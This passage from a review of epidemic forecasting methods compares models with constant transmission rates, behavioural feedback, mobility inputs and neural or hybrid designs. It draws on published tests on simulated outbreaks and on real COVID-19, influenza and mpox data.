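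Temfack and Wyse conclude that no model can reliably forecast such a turning point unless the data contain early signs of it. This is true of their simulation, where β changed on preset dates regardless of the number of cases. In Eksin and colleagues' simulations, contacts depended on cases, so a model with the right rule could predict how people would behave. Whether a model can anticipate a change in behaviour therefore depends partly on what causes the change. It is easier to predict when people will respond to rising deaths than when they will respond to a government announcement, because the model would also have to predict the date of the announcement.

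Methods for estimating Rt can be slow to detect a change. *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* (2026) tested such methods on simulated epidemics in which Rt jumped once or twice, with 100 simulations of each kind. EpiEstim, a widely used program, lagged at every change, and EpiNow2, another program, smoothed the jumps out. The paper's own neural-network method detected both changes in the two-jump epidemics with a median delay of one time step. In one of the 100 single-jump epidemics, it treated the change as noise. The paper tested estimates of current Rt, not forecasts, but a forecast that starts from a late estimate carries the error forward.

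### A comparison on 324 outbreaks

The largest of these experiments compares many ordinary forecasting models on varied outbreaks. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) used Covasim, a COVID-19 simulator that follows individual people, to model a population of one million with Sweden's age structure. They halved, kept or doubled each of four features of the disease, such as the chance that a symptomatic case becomes severe, which gave 81 diseases. They ran each disease with four patterns of mobility: constant, seasonal, abrupt lockdowns, and real data from a Swedish region during COVID-19. This produced 324 series of hospital patient numbers, each 300 days long.

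Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients 7 and 14 days ahead. Seven were data-driven, including ARIMA, a fitted exponential curve, and VAR (vector autoregression), which predicts hospital patients, infections and mobility together from the recent values of all three. The baseline was the average of the past seven days. The other seven were compartmental. Four had a constant β. Béchade and colleagues refitted it to the whole outbreak so far, then shifted the forecast to start from the latest patient count. The other three were mobility-driven and assumed that the latest trend in mobility would continue.

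The table gives results for six of the models. The rank is based on WIS and runs from 0 (always the best) to 1 (always the worst). The error is the average percentage error after removing each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

| Model | Rank, 7 days | Rank, 14 days | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.26 | 0.29 | 31% | 110% |
| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 32% | 135% |
| Exponential curve | 0.55 | 0.54 | 17% | 39% |
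| Best model with constant β | 0.36 | 0.35 | 24% | 47% |
| Mobility-driven SEIR | 0.38 | 0.37 | 21% | 41% |
| Baseline | 0.62 | 0.56 | 55% | 100% |

Every model was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. VAR had the best average rank, but its errors were much larger than the exponential curve's, which suggests it was usually close but occasionally far off. The exponential curve had the smallest percentage errors but ranked poorly on WIS because its ranges were sometimes far too wide.

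All seven compartmental models rose in rank between 7 and 14 days, while VAR, ARIMA and the other autoregressive models fell. The changes were small, and VAR still ranked first on WIS at 14 days. The difference is clearer in the percentage errors, which roughly doubled for the best constant-β model and the mobility-driven SEIR model but rose at least 3.5-fold for VAR and ARIMA.

Accuracy also depended on how fast the infection was spreading on the forecast date. VAR did best when Rt was 1.2 or higher, with an average rank of 0.13 or better, but six models beat it when Rt was between 0.5 and 0.8. The mobility-driven SEIR model ranked first when Rt was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when Rt was between 1.2 and 3. Giving a constant-β model recovery rates that matched the simulator's, instead of estimating them from the data, slightly improved its WIS ranks but worsened the ranks of its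 central forecasts.

These results don't show that a constant β is safe. Mobility in Covasim followed a preset pattern and did not respond to hospital numbers, so no model could benefit from representing feedback. The horizons were also short enough that correcting the starting point mattered a great deal.

Béchade and colleagues also combined the 14 models into six ensembles. Three beat every individual model on WIS: the median of all the forecasts, a weighted average tuned to minimise WIS, and a "rank-based" ensemble that switched to the five models with the best record at the current Rt. When the individual models disagreed more, the median ensemble's later error tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.51), so forecasters can use disagreement as an early warning of error.

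Béchade and colleagues then ran the same models on real COVID-19 hospital data from 2020. In Sweden, the rank-based ensemble scored slightly better than the median ensemble, with an average WIS of 73.8 against 77.4. Sweden was not a fully independent test, because Swedish mobility data had helped generate the simulated outbreaks. The researchers think the resulting bias is limited, since the median ensemble scored better in Czechia (55.7) than in Sweden. But a lower WIS in another country may only reflect smaller patient numbers.

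Across Sweden, Czechia, Belgium, France and the United States, the simpler median ensemble had an average error of 27% at 14 days, compared with 56% for the rank-based ensemble, which still used the weights from the simulated outbreaks. Only one of the 13 individual models, a compartmental model with a constant β, beat the baseline's 38%. On the simulated outbreaks, eight of the 13 had beaten the baseline on the same measure.

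Feedback may explain part of this gap. In the simulated outbreaks, Rt was between 0.8 and 1.2 at only 15% of the forecast points, so patient numbers were usually rising or falling fast and the baseline forecast of no change did badly. In real epidemics, Rt tends to stay closer to 1, which favours the baseline. A simulation without feedback can therefore make forecasting models look more useful than they are.

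### When a model shares the simulator's assumptions

A forecasting model has an advantage when it is tested on epidemics simulated under its own assumptions. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) generated epidemics with an SEIR model and a constant R0 of 1.5 or 2. They then made forecasts with two models that used the same equations: a conventional compartmental model and a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. Each week, they refitted R0 to all the data so far, giving the latest week twice the weight of the one before. Both models forecast better than the baseline.

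With the same weekly refitting, the conventional model and the neural network both did worse than the baseline on deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. Rama and colleagues had deliberately left out lockdowns and mobility, and they allowed R0 to vary only between 1.3 and 3. Because R0 was always above 1, the models could not represent a decline caused by people staying at home. The conventional model had been slightly more accurate on the simulated epidemics, but the neural network did better in London.

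More flexible models can have the same problem. Su and colleagues tested a hybrid model in which neural networks learn the rates of a compartmental model with waning immunity. It forecast a simulated epidemic of that type accurately from infection counts alone, but failed on real data on flu-like illness with several waves. They attribute the failure to influences such as season and waning immunity, which cannot be identified from infection counts alone.

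A forecasting model that uses the same equations as the simulator doesn't necessarily forecast better. Temfack and Wyse simulated an epidemic using an SEIR model with smoothly changing transmission. Compared with the Hawkes process, their SEIR forecasting model had half the typical error for cases but more than twice the error for Rt.

Green and colleagues show how much the choice of simulator can matter. They simulated epidemics in networks of sexual partners and compared several rules for how Rt changes after the forecast date. They scored the fourth week of each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, which, like WIS, evaluates a whole range of outcomes. Lower scores are better, and they can be compared only within a column because the epidemics differ in size.

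| Assumption about Rt | Simulation: everyone has equally many partners | Simulation: realistic network | Real mpox outbreak, London 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 86 | 910 | 381 |
| Falls along a smooth curve over time | 400 | 125 | 28 |
| Falls as total infections rise | 459 | 156 | 439 |

The random-walk model forecast best when everyone had the same number of partners and worst in the realistic network, where a few men had very many. In that network, the infection reached the men with the most partners early, and Rt fell quickly once they could no longer catch it or pass it on. The model overpredicted at every stage of these epidemics. Nobody in the simulation changed their behaviour, so this kind of overprediction does not prove that people became more careful.

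The model in which Rt falls as total infections rise did well in the realistic simulations but badly in London. In the simulations, Rt fell steadily as infections accumulated, as the model assumes, and the researchers gave the model the exact population size and timing of transmission. Green and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations in early case counts hid the relationship between Rt and total infections in the real outbreaks.

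The smooth curve over time had the best score in all five cities they studied, but they caution that this does not show why Rt fell. Vaccination, changes in behaviour and the early infection of the most connected men could each explain the decline. Separating these causes would require other data, such as repeated surveys of how many partners people have.

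## COVID-19 data refitted after the event

Researchers can also fit versions of a model with and without behavioural feedback to the same data from a past epidemic. Fitting the whole record shows how closely each version can follow a completed curve. To test whether a version could have predicted what came next, researchers can fit it to only the early data and forecast the rest. Such forecast tests are rarer. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, in which 68% of studies fitted their model to observed data but only 25% compared its forecasts with observed data.

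### A constant β fitted to a whole wave

Pant and colleagues fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 20 US locations (19 states and Washington DC) between 1 March and 1 July 2020. They chose this period because it came before vaccines and the major variants, so changes in behaviour were the main influence on transmission. One model had a constant β, and the other three used the exponential, rational and mixed feedback rules described earlier.

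All four models assumed a latent period of three days and an infectious period of ten. The researchers estimated R0, the initial number of infectious people, the death rate and, in the feedback models, the public's sensitivity to deaths. They simulated deaths with many random combinations of these values and kept the 1,000 whose curves came close enough to the data. They then repeated the process with new combinations near those and a stricter limit on the error.

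In most locations, deaths rose steeply and then declined slowly. The constant-β model fell too fast after the peak, while the feedback models followed the slow decline. The table compares the constant-β model with the mixed feedback model in seven of the 20 locations. The error is the sum of squared differences between model and data, divided by the sum of squared daily deaths. The Bayes factor measures how much more strongly the data support the feedback model than the constant-β model, so a value below 1 favours the constant-β model.

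| Location | Error, constant β | Error, mixed feedback | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington DC | 0.029 | 0.013 | 11,551 |
| Indiana | 0.090 | 0.009 | 126 |
| Wisconsin | 0.254 | 0.056 | 105 |
| Massachusetts | 0.038 | 0.014 | 23 |
| New Jersey | 0.043 | 0.015 | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
| New York | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.02 |

Each of the three feedback models did better than the constant-β model in at least 18 of the 20 locations, on both measures. Some improvement in fit was almost guaranteed because, as Pant and colleagues acknowledge, a feedback model has one extra parameter and becomes identical to the constant-β model when the public ignores deaths. The Bayes factor is a fairer comparison because it averages over all the parameter values allowed before fitting, and so penalises an extra parameter that seldom improves the fit.

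Pant and colleagues kept 20 locations and excluded 31 others, mostly because they had too few deaths, because deaths peaked less than three weeks before 1 July, or because deaths in the last two weeks still averaged more than 40% of the peak. These rules removed places where deaths were still rising or had levelled off. A constant β fits a plateau badly, so the exclusions probably did not favour feedback. However, the results apply only to places with one clear and nearly complete wave.

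A constant β can fit well even where behaviour changed a great deal. New York had strict measures and well-documented changes in behaviour, yet deaths rose and fell at similar speeds, and the data strongly favoured a constant β. Pant and colleagues point out that a fast decline may mean either that people hardly responded or that they responded so quickly that transmission collapsed. Their models cannot distinguish these explanations, so the shape of the curve is not a reliable guide to how people behaved.

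### Why R0 came out lower and the total higher

In all 20 locations, the constant-β model gave a lower R0 than the mixed feedback model, by a median of 1.26 (range 0.15 to 2.67). A less transmissible infection would normally be expected to reach fewer people, but the constant-β model also gave a larger final size in all 20, by a median of 2.96 percentage points and by as much as 7.87 points in Wisconsin.

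A constant β averages normal and cautious behaviour, so the estimated R0 is too low. But because β does not fall as deaths rise, the model leaves out the caution that would have reduced total deaths.

One of the simulated epidemics from the section on mathematics shows how both errors can occur together. Its R0 was 3, people responded to current infections, and 69% of the population eventually caught the infection. A constant-β model reaches 69% with an R0 of 1.7. If a forecaster fits a constant β to this epidemic and estimates R0 at 2, the estimate is too low, but the model's forecast that 80% of people will catch the infection is too high. Any estimate between 1.7 and 3 produces both errors.

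An estimate below 1.7 would make both numbers too low. This happened in the Kalman filter example, where matching β to conditions at the peak led to a forecast of 35%. Pant and colleagues fitted whole waves, including the steep early rise, which probably kept their estimates of R0 high enough to produce the paradox. A forecaster who fits only recent weeks may underestimate the total instead.

The gap in final size is modest partly because people in these feedback models respond only to current deaths. As shown earlier, at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population must then catch the infection, and the feedback models' higher R0 raises that minimum. The 2.96-point gap is between two models' projections, which assume no vaccines, new variants or reinfection, so the American data cannot show which final size was closer to the truth.

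To test whether missing feedback alone could cause both errors, Pant and colleagues simulated deaths with their feedback models, using parameters based on Massachusetts and several strengths of response. They added a little noise, then fitted the simulated data with a constant-β model and with the feedback model that generated them. The constant-β model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the response strengthened. The feedback model recovered the true values.

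The experiment shows that missing feedback is enough to produce the paradox, but not that feedback caused the gap in the real data. In the simulations, deaths declined slowly because people relaxed as deaths fell. In a real state, deaths can also decline slowly because the epidemic reaches different cities or age groups at different times. In a feedback model fitted to statewide deaths, both patterns would appear as changing behaviour.

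### Daily refitting during the 2009 flu pandemic

An older influenza study, *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* (Springborn, Chowell and colleagues, 2015), found the same bias in transmission and tracked it from day to day. The researchers fitted three SEIR models to 41 days of confirmed cases from the H1N1 outbreak in central Mexico in April and May 2009. The government closed schools in metropolitan Mexico City on 24 April, and further restrictions followed. In the first model β was constant, in the second it could take a different value while restrictions were in force, and in the third it varied daily with how much television people watched at home, a proxy for time spent away from others.

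The constant-β model's estimate of the chance of infection per contact was 12% lower than those of the other two models. Springborn and colleagues then repeated the fits as if each day's data had just arrived. All three models gave similar estimates until 24 April, after which the constant-β model's estimate fell every day while the others stayed roughly level. Each fit still included all the data from before the restrictions, so the estimate lagged behind the change.

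As a result, the constant-β model systematically predicted too many cases four days ahead. The models that allowed for behaviour had much smaller errors, although by the end of the restrictions they overpredicted too. These forecasts were close to estimates of the present, because the researchers assumed that case reports arrived four days late but television data were available immediately. The models therefore did not need a forecast of behaviour over those four days.

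Television viewing rose by about 20% in the first week of restrictions, then drifted back almost to normal before the restrictions ended. That drift should have meant more contacts and more cases, but cases fell. The model with a single step in β fitted the full period better than the one with daily behavioural data. People may have switched to other activities at home, or worn masks and washed their hands more often, which television viewing would not measure.

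### Forecasting the next wave with and without feedback

A better fit to one wave does not guarantee a better forecast of the next. *Pandemic waves as the outcome of coupled behaviour and disease dynamics* (Frimpong and Bauch, 2026) tested this by fitting two models to the spring 2020 wave of COVID-19 in 13 European countries and comparing their forecasts with the next wave later that year. The first was an SIR model with seasonal changes in transmission. The second, SIRx, also included people who start or stop taking precautions depending on the number of cases, the burden of the precautions and what others are doing.

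The plain SIR model fitted the spring wave better than SIRx in nine of the 13 countries, but its forecasts of the second wave were much worse. On average, it forecast a peak about 14 times as high as the real one, compared with about 2.5 times for SIRx. In the plain model, rising cases do not make anyone more careful, so only the season and growing immunity can slow the wave.

SIRx was less successful at predicting when the second wave would peak. Across the 13 countries, its predicted date was on average only five days late, while the SIR model's was 25 days early, but both models made large errors in both directions. Each came within a week of the true peak in only three countries. The ranges around SIRx's forecasts usually contained the right date, but they were too wide to narrow it down much. SIRx also failed in Belarus and Finland, where the fitted model had nobody taking precautions.

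Frimpong and Bauch fitted SIRx to case counts and an index of how strict government measures were, but they fitted the SIR model to case counts alone. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of SIRx's feedback rule from the benefit of the extra data. Still, the SIR model overshot by so much that a forecaster probably could not have used it safely for the autumn.

Hong and colleagues forecast infections two and three months ahead in four US states, using the model described earlier, in which the share of people who comply with distancing varies. They estimated the model's four behavioural parameters from 120 days of data, then compared the results with those of the same SEIR model with compliance set to zero. The table shows the typical error in the number of infectious people per 10,000 population.

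| State | Horizon | With feedback | Without feedback | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 60 days | 9.8 | 14.8 | −34% |
| Texas | 90 days | 12.2 | 24.4 | −50% |
| Arizona | 60 days | 5.1 | 11.6 | −56% |
| Arizona | 90 days | 15.6 | 26.7 | −42% |
| California | 60 days | 3.9 | 7.5 | −47% |
| California | 90 days | 11.2 | 16.3 | −31% |
| Colorado | 60 days | 2.7 | 2.8 | −5% |
| Colorado | 90 days | 4.3 | 4.0 | +6% |

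Feedback reduced the error by 31% to 56% in Texas, Arizona and California. In Colorado it made little difference at 60 days and slightly increased the error at 90. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the seasonal pattern they assumed for transmission, which was strong enough in Colorado to produce a winter wave without any change in behaviour.

The comparison has a serious weakness because Hong and colleagues describe fitting only the feedback model. The plain SEIR model took its transmission rates from published estimates and assumptions about each state's climate, without adjusting any parameter to the 120 days of data. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of representing behaviour with the benefit of fitting a model to local data.

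The plain model's errors suggest that this matters. In the three states where it did badly, it forecast a rapid fall in infections and missed the resurgence that followed. Its central values imply an R0 of at least 1.7 even in summer, so infections could fall only if a large share of the simulated population was already immune, because the model had simulated months of spread without anyone taking precautions. Fitting even a single multiplier on transmission to the hospital data would probably have avoided much of this error. The plain model also let β vary with the season, so it was not strictly a fixed-parameter model.

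With 90 days of data from Texas, the feedback model's central forecast was consistently too low. With 120 or 150 days, it captured the timing and size of the second peak. In California, it missed both with all three amounts of data. Hong and colleagues suggest that a single statewide response could not represent regions with different policies.

### Feedback rules against mobility data

Forecasters can also measure behaviour directly instead of inferring it from illness. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared the two approaches on the first COVID-19 wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. All three of their models had the same SEIR core with ten age groups, and they differed only in how contacts changed:

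- The mobility-driven model used Google data on visits to places such as shops and workplaces. If visits fell by 40%, contacts fell to 0.6², or 36% of normal, on the reasoning that both people in a contact have to be out.
- The model with behavioural compartments divided susceptible people into ordinary and cautious groups. Reported deaths moved people into the cautious group, and they returned to normal behaviour faster when more people around them were behaving normally.
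- The model with a nonlinear force of infection, meaning the rate at which a susceptible person catches the disease, reduced that rate as the previous day's deaths and total deaths rose.

Each week, the researchers fitted the models to weekly deaths up to that point and forecast the next four weeks. They divided each model's WIS by that of the last-value baseline, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

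| Model | Median relative WIS | Forecasts better than baseline | Regions where it had the best median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural compartments | 0.64 | Nearly 70% | 3 |
| Mobility-driven | 0.67 | 60% | 6 |
| Nonlinear force of infection | 0.83 | 58% | 0 |

The mobility-driven model had the best median in six regions, but it was clearly different from the compartmental feedback model in only three of them. The compartmental feedback model was clearly better in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid, and slightly better when the researchers pooled all the forecasts. In Bogotá, the mobility-driven model did significantly worse than the baseline.

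The mobility-driven model did not perform best, for two reasons. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people stayed at home in March and April 2020 in response to the global emergency, but deaths rose later, so the model estimated that Rt had dropped below 1 far too early. Visits to shops and workplaces are also an uncertain guide to the contacts that spread infection, and mobility data are poorer in many low- and middle-income countries.

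The other reason is that mobility data end on the forecast date, so Gozzi and colleagues held mobility at its last observed level for all four weeks. The feedback models had only a rule inferred from deaths, but that rule kept operating during the forecast. Over four weeks, the two approaches forecast about equally well.

This study does not test a fixed β, because behaviour varied in all three models. The last-value baseline cannot replace a fixed-β model, and it is easy to beat in a first wave, when deaths rise and fall quickly. Gozzi and colleagues also fitted growth curves that level off, either singly or as two overlapping curves, with no transmission equations. The behavioural models consistently forecast better than these curves. Averaging the three behavioural models improved on the individual models in most cases.

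The forecasts also used death counts as they stood years later. A forecaster in April 2020 would have had incomplete figures for recent weeks. Gozzi and colleagues accept that using incomplete figures could change performance, but they expect it to affect all three models equally.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree about the disease

In Santiago, the mobility-driven model estimated R0 at 4.20, while the model with behavioural compartments estimated 1.87 and the model with a nonlinear force of infection 1.77. The mobility-driven and behavioural-compartment models fitted weekly deaths almost equally well, with average errors of 24% and 25% of mean weekly deaths. The three R0 estimates were much closer in London, where they ranged from 2.38 to 2.77.

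This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data can determine a parameter's value. A very transmissible virus among cautious people can produce the same deaths as a less transmissible one among people who have changed their behaviour little. The difference matters when behaviour returns to normal. Infections would then keep growing until 76% of people were immune if R0 were 4.20, but only until 47% were immune if it were 1.87.

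Gozzi and colleagues checked each model separately and found no sign that its parameters were unidentifiable within the ranges they explored. The models still disagreed over Santiago, where the ranges around the R0 estimates of 4.20 and 1.87 did not come close to overlapping. This can happen because the data may determine a model's parameters well if that model is assumed to be correct, but may not show which model is correct. The narrow range around each R0 estimate therefore understates the uncertainty.

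Parameters can also be uncertain within a single model. When Hong and colleagues tested their method on six simulated epidemic scenarios, it matched the infection curve equally well in all of them and recovered the behavioural parameters almost exactly in four. In the other two, which had a single sharp peak, the forecasts were still accurate, but the errors in the four parameters added up to more than 3, when the true values added up to less than 5 in absolute size. A model can therefore forecast the epidemic it was fitted to even when its parameters misrepresent why people behaved as they did. This matters if a government wants to know what would happen under a different policy.

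A first wave may contain too little information about behaviour. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, ran simulations in which the model had the right form and the disease data were comprehensive and accurate. With data from only the first wave, the estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased because people's reactions lagged behind the risk by about as long as a wave lasts. The same problem could affect the American fits, which covered a single wave. Pant and colleagues recovered the true parameters in a test on synthetic data, but their simulated public responded to deaths immediately.

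Longer records do not necessarily make it possible to separate transmission from people's response to the epidemic. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026) fitted several waves in New York City and found that a change in the estimate of one could compensate for a change in the other. Transmission may have been higher in the third wave than in earlier ones, but the estimated ranges overlapped too much to establish this. According to the paper, making the transmission model more flexible is unlikely to help.

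Feedback models can also wrongly attribute the effects of other changes to behaviour. Gozzi and colleagues give reporting errors and more transmissible variants as examples. Suppose people have cut their contacts to 40% of normal and a variant arrives that is 50% more transmissible. Transmission rises from 40% to 60% of its original level. A feedback model that does not include the variant would fit this as a rise in contacts to 60% of normal. If everyone then returned to normal, transmission would be 1.5 times the highest value the model allows, and the forecast would be far too low.

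### When the share of infections detected changes

Behaviour also affects the data, because a case enters the statistics only if someone seeks care or a test. *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence* (2024) describes how changes in care-seeking during a flu season distort the apparent timing, size and sharpness of the peak. Suppose infections are steady, but worry about the disease raises the share that doctors detect from 2% to 4% over two weeks. Reported cases would double. A model that assumes constant detection and a ten-day infectious period would estimate Rt at 1.5 instead of 1 and forecast that cases would quadruple over the next four weeks.

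Worried people reduce their contacts, which lowers transmission, but they also get tested more readily, which raises reported cases. For a while, the case curve may therefore hide the drop in transmission that a feedback model is supposed to detect.

*The tale of two assumptions* (2025) compared two versions of an SIR model of influenza in Alberta, Canada, between 2016 and 2019. One used a constant detection rate, and the other used a rate that changed over the season. Both fitted complete seasons accurately. When fitted to only part of a season and used to forecast the rest, they gave significantly different results, and the version with changing detection predicted the timing of the peak four weeks in advance. The two versions also gave significantly different estimates of the number of infections per detected case.

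As with the SIR model in Europe, a good fit to past data did not show which assumption would forecast well. To account for changes in detection during an epidemic, forecasters need current information on how many ill people seek care and get tested, so the paper on surveillance biases recommends adding behaviour surveys to routine monitoring.

Severely ill people usually need care whatever they think of the risk, so using hospital admissions or deaths reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hong and colleagues had no direct count of infections, so they estimated infections from hospital admissions, assuming that 7% of infected people were admitted about nine days later. If that share fell, for example because more of the infected were young, the estimates would show a drop in infections that had not happened. In the feedback model, this drop would then appear to come from people following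 the rules.

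## Tests of data-driven and hybrid models

Data-driven models are supposed to avoid the bias of a fixed transmission rate by updating, but some of the methods forecasters use to update them respond to a change in behaviour much sooner than others.

### How a data-driven model takes in new data

A neural network uses numerical weights to turn inputs, such as the last 12 weeks of case counts, into a forecast. Training adjusts the weights until the network's forecasts of past weeks come close to what happened. Each new forecast uses new data as inputs, but the weights change only if the network is trained further.

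| Way of updating | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | All the weights, trained again from scratch | In training |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | The existing weights, adjusted slightly to fit new data | In training |
| Conditioning on the latest values | The numbers fed into the model | At prediction |
| Reading new text, such as a report on a variant | The text fed into the model | At prediction |

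Forecasters can refit a model on all the data so far (a growing window) or on only the most recent data (a sliding window). As with estimates of β, a shorter window reflects current behaviour better.

Conditioning a model on recent data updates its forecasts faster than retraining it. As in an autoregression, the next forecast starts from the latest values, without any change to the weights. But the weights, which were fitted to earlier data, still determine what the model predicts after a slowdown. Text inputs can include news that has not yet affected case counts, such as a lockdown that starts tomorrow. A model can use that news only if it has learned what usually follows similar announcements.

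Refitting is slowest to capture a change in behaviour at long horizons. To learn to forecast 28 days ahead in one step, a model needs examples that pair inputs up to one date with the outcome 28 days later. If a lockdown starts on 1 March, then on 15 March the newest complete example pairs inputs up to 15 February with the outcome on 15 March. The first example whose inputs include the lockdown is complete only on 29 March.

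### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines a neural network with transmission equations. In some hybrids the network supplies β(t) and the equations calculate the infections. In others the network makes the forecast, and the equations only constrain its training.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SpatialEpiBench*, describe a simple constraint of this kind. Besides its ordinary forecast ŷ, the network estimates β and γ from the latest observations, and an SIR model uses them to make another forecast, r. Training then minimises

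error of ŷ + λ × error of r

where λ sets how much the SIR forecast counts. β gets a new value on every forecast date, but the SIR equations keep it constant from that date to the horizon. This part of the hybrid therefore makes the same assumption about future behaviour as a fixed-parameter model refitted to recent data.

SL-BiLEM, the model by Wang and colleagues, puts the network inside the equations. It is an SEIR model whose transmission rate is a product of four factors:

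β(t) = β₀ × m_policy × m_media × m_comp

Here β₀ is transmission under normal behaviour. Each m equals 1 − ρx, where x measures the strength of an influence from 0 to 1 and ρ is the largest reduction in transmission that the influence can cause.

- For policy, x is the strictness of government rules, s.
- For media, x adds up recent news events. The effect of each event fades over time, to 37% of its initial size after two weeks.
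- For compliance, x is c = f(r, s), the output of a small neural network. Its inputs are s and a risk signal r, which is the past week's cases divided by 1% of the population, up to a maximum of 1.

Wang and colleagues constrain f so that compliance never falls when risk or strictness rises. They also penalise abrupt changes and limit the change in m_comp to 0.1 a day by default.

Take a town of 100,000 people with 500 cases in the past week, so that r is 0.5. Suppose the rules are mild (s = 0.2), there is no media effect and the network puts compliance at 0.5. With the default values β₀ = 0.3, ρ_policy = 0.5 and ρ_comp = 0.4,

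β = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216

With the default γ of 0.1 and nearly everyone susceptible, Rt is about 2.2. If a lockdown raises s to 0.9, m_policy drops to 0.55 and β falls to 0.132 on the same day, before any change appears in the case counts. If compliance then rises to its maximum, m_comp takes at least two days to fall to 0.6, which brings Rt to 0.99.

The values of ρ therefore strongly affect Rt. With these defaults, even the strictest lockdown with full compliance would bring Rt down only to 0.9. With ρ_policy at 0.8, the top of the range that Wang and colleagues allow, it would bring Rt down to 0.36. The two settings are hard to tell apart in data from a period of mild rules, because they cut transmission by 15% and 24% at s = 0.3, compared with 45% and 72% at s = 0.9.

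Under the compliance function, the same risk and rules always lead towards the same compliance, so it also cannot represent people who tire of precautions. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one part of a school outbreak and applied it to a nearby period, its error was 20% higher than that of a function fitted to that period. For a more distant period, the error was 58% higher.

### Forecasts across a lockdown

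Wang and colleagues compared SL-BiLEM with seven other models on three small outbreaks: COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship in 2020, influenza in a British boarding school in 1978 and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district in 2022. In a separate test, they trained five models on 20 days with mild restrictions and forecast the next 15 days, which were under a strict lockdown. The table shows root mean square errors, and a dash marks models they did not run on the lockdown test. TCN is a purely data-driven neural network, and EARTH and Neural ODE are hybrids.

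| Model | Cruise ship | Boarding school | Illinois schools | Lockdown test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR, constant β | 102.2 | 59.7 | 22.5 | – |
| SEIR, β drops on the policy date | 43.3 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| SEIR, β drops when cases pass a threshold | 45.1 | 18.8 | 6.9 | – |
| TCN | 38.3 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 90.9 |
| EARTH | 52.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 34.2 |
| Neural ODE | 163.3 | 56.8 | 108.3 | – |
| SL-BiLEM | 34.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.9 |

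The constant-β model had 2.7 to 6 times the error of the TCN across the three outbreaks. Allowing a single drop in β cut its error by more than half. In the lockdown test, however, the TCN had about four times the error of the SEIR model with a drop in β. This result supports Wang and colleagues' argument that data-driven forecasts fail when policy changes.

However, the test favoured SL-BiLEM and the SEIR model with a policy date, because they used information about the lockdown, while the TCN and EARTH had no input for policy. Every model trained only on the first 20 days, so the test measures the error when a lockdown begins, not how quickly a model recovers when it is updated with new data. Giving the TCN the policy data would have helped little, because its training period contained no strict lockdown. SL-BiLEM could forecast the effect of one because its formula already assumes that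 transmission falls in proportion to strictness.

Wang and colleagues report that the lockdown raised the TCN's error by 1,142% and SL-BiLEM's by 53%. They calculate these increases from the errors in the Illinois test, so the percentages compare two different sets of forecasts. They also report a 76% improvement over "neural-mechanistic baselines", but this figure compares SL-BiLEM only with EARTH, on the 14-day school outbreak. EARTH needs data from several regions, which a single school does not have. In Illinois, the SEIR model with a threshold was slightly more accurate than SL-BiLEM.

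In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise much scenario analysis for holding disease dynamics and case reporting fixed, as well as people's behaviour. They propose "world models", learned simulators that represent the hidden state of an epidemic, including infections, immunity and behaviour, and how government action changes it. Government action can also alter the data, for instance by changing who gets tested. Their three case studies illustrate these problems but do not test forecast accuracy.

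Memon and colleagues also explain why data on behaviour can lead to wrong forecasts. In a Kenyan study they cite, 12% of people reported not wearing a mask, but observers found that nearly 90% were not. A constant gap might do little harm, because a fitted β₀ would compensate for it. If the gap widened when a government began to enforce a mandate, the change would look like better compliance in the data, and the model would forecast too few cases.

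### Frequent retraining

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 forecasting methods, including ARIMA and 11 neural networks that also use data from neighbouring regions. They used 11 datasets from the United States, Canada and Australia, mostly on COVID-19, and forecast up to four weeks ahead. They retrained each network from scratch every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations. They used the newest 20 of these to choose between trained versions, so the weights came mainly from older data.

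Every method did worse than the last-value baseline on more than half of its forecasts. Lyu and colleagues then scored only the outbreaks, when cases were rising and a forecast of no change should do badly. All but two methods were still significantly worse than the baseline. Some of the networks detected a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri only near its end.

All the methods strongly underpredicted during outbreaks and slightly overpredicted at other times, so frequent retraining did not remove bias. Part of this pattern comes from how Lyu and colleagues defined an outbreak. They used the complete series to identify periods of rising cases, and any forecaster without knowledge of the future will tend to underpredict in periods chosen because cases rose. However, this definition does not explain why most methods had larger errors than the baseline, which also underpredicts whenever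 cases rise.

Adding epidemic equations helped some networks. Where the SIR constraint and two related methods worked, they often cut the error by 5% to 15%, but adding a constraint or another adjustment made a model worse more often than better. When Lyu and colleagues picked the best combination for each network and dataset, the average error fell by 9%. This figure is optimistic because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance. The study did not include a stand-alone compartmental model, so the results do not show whether one would have done better.

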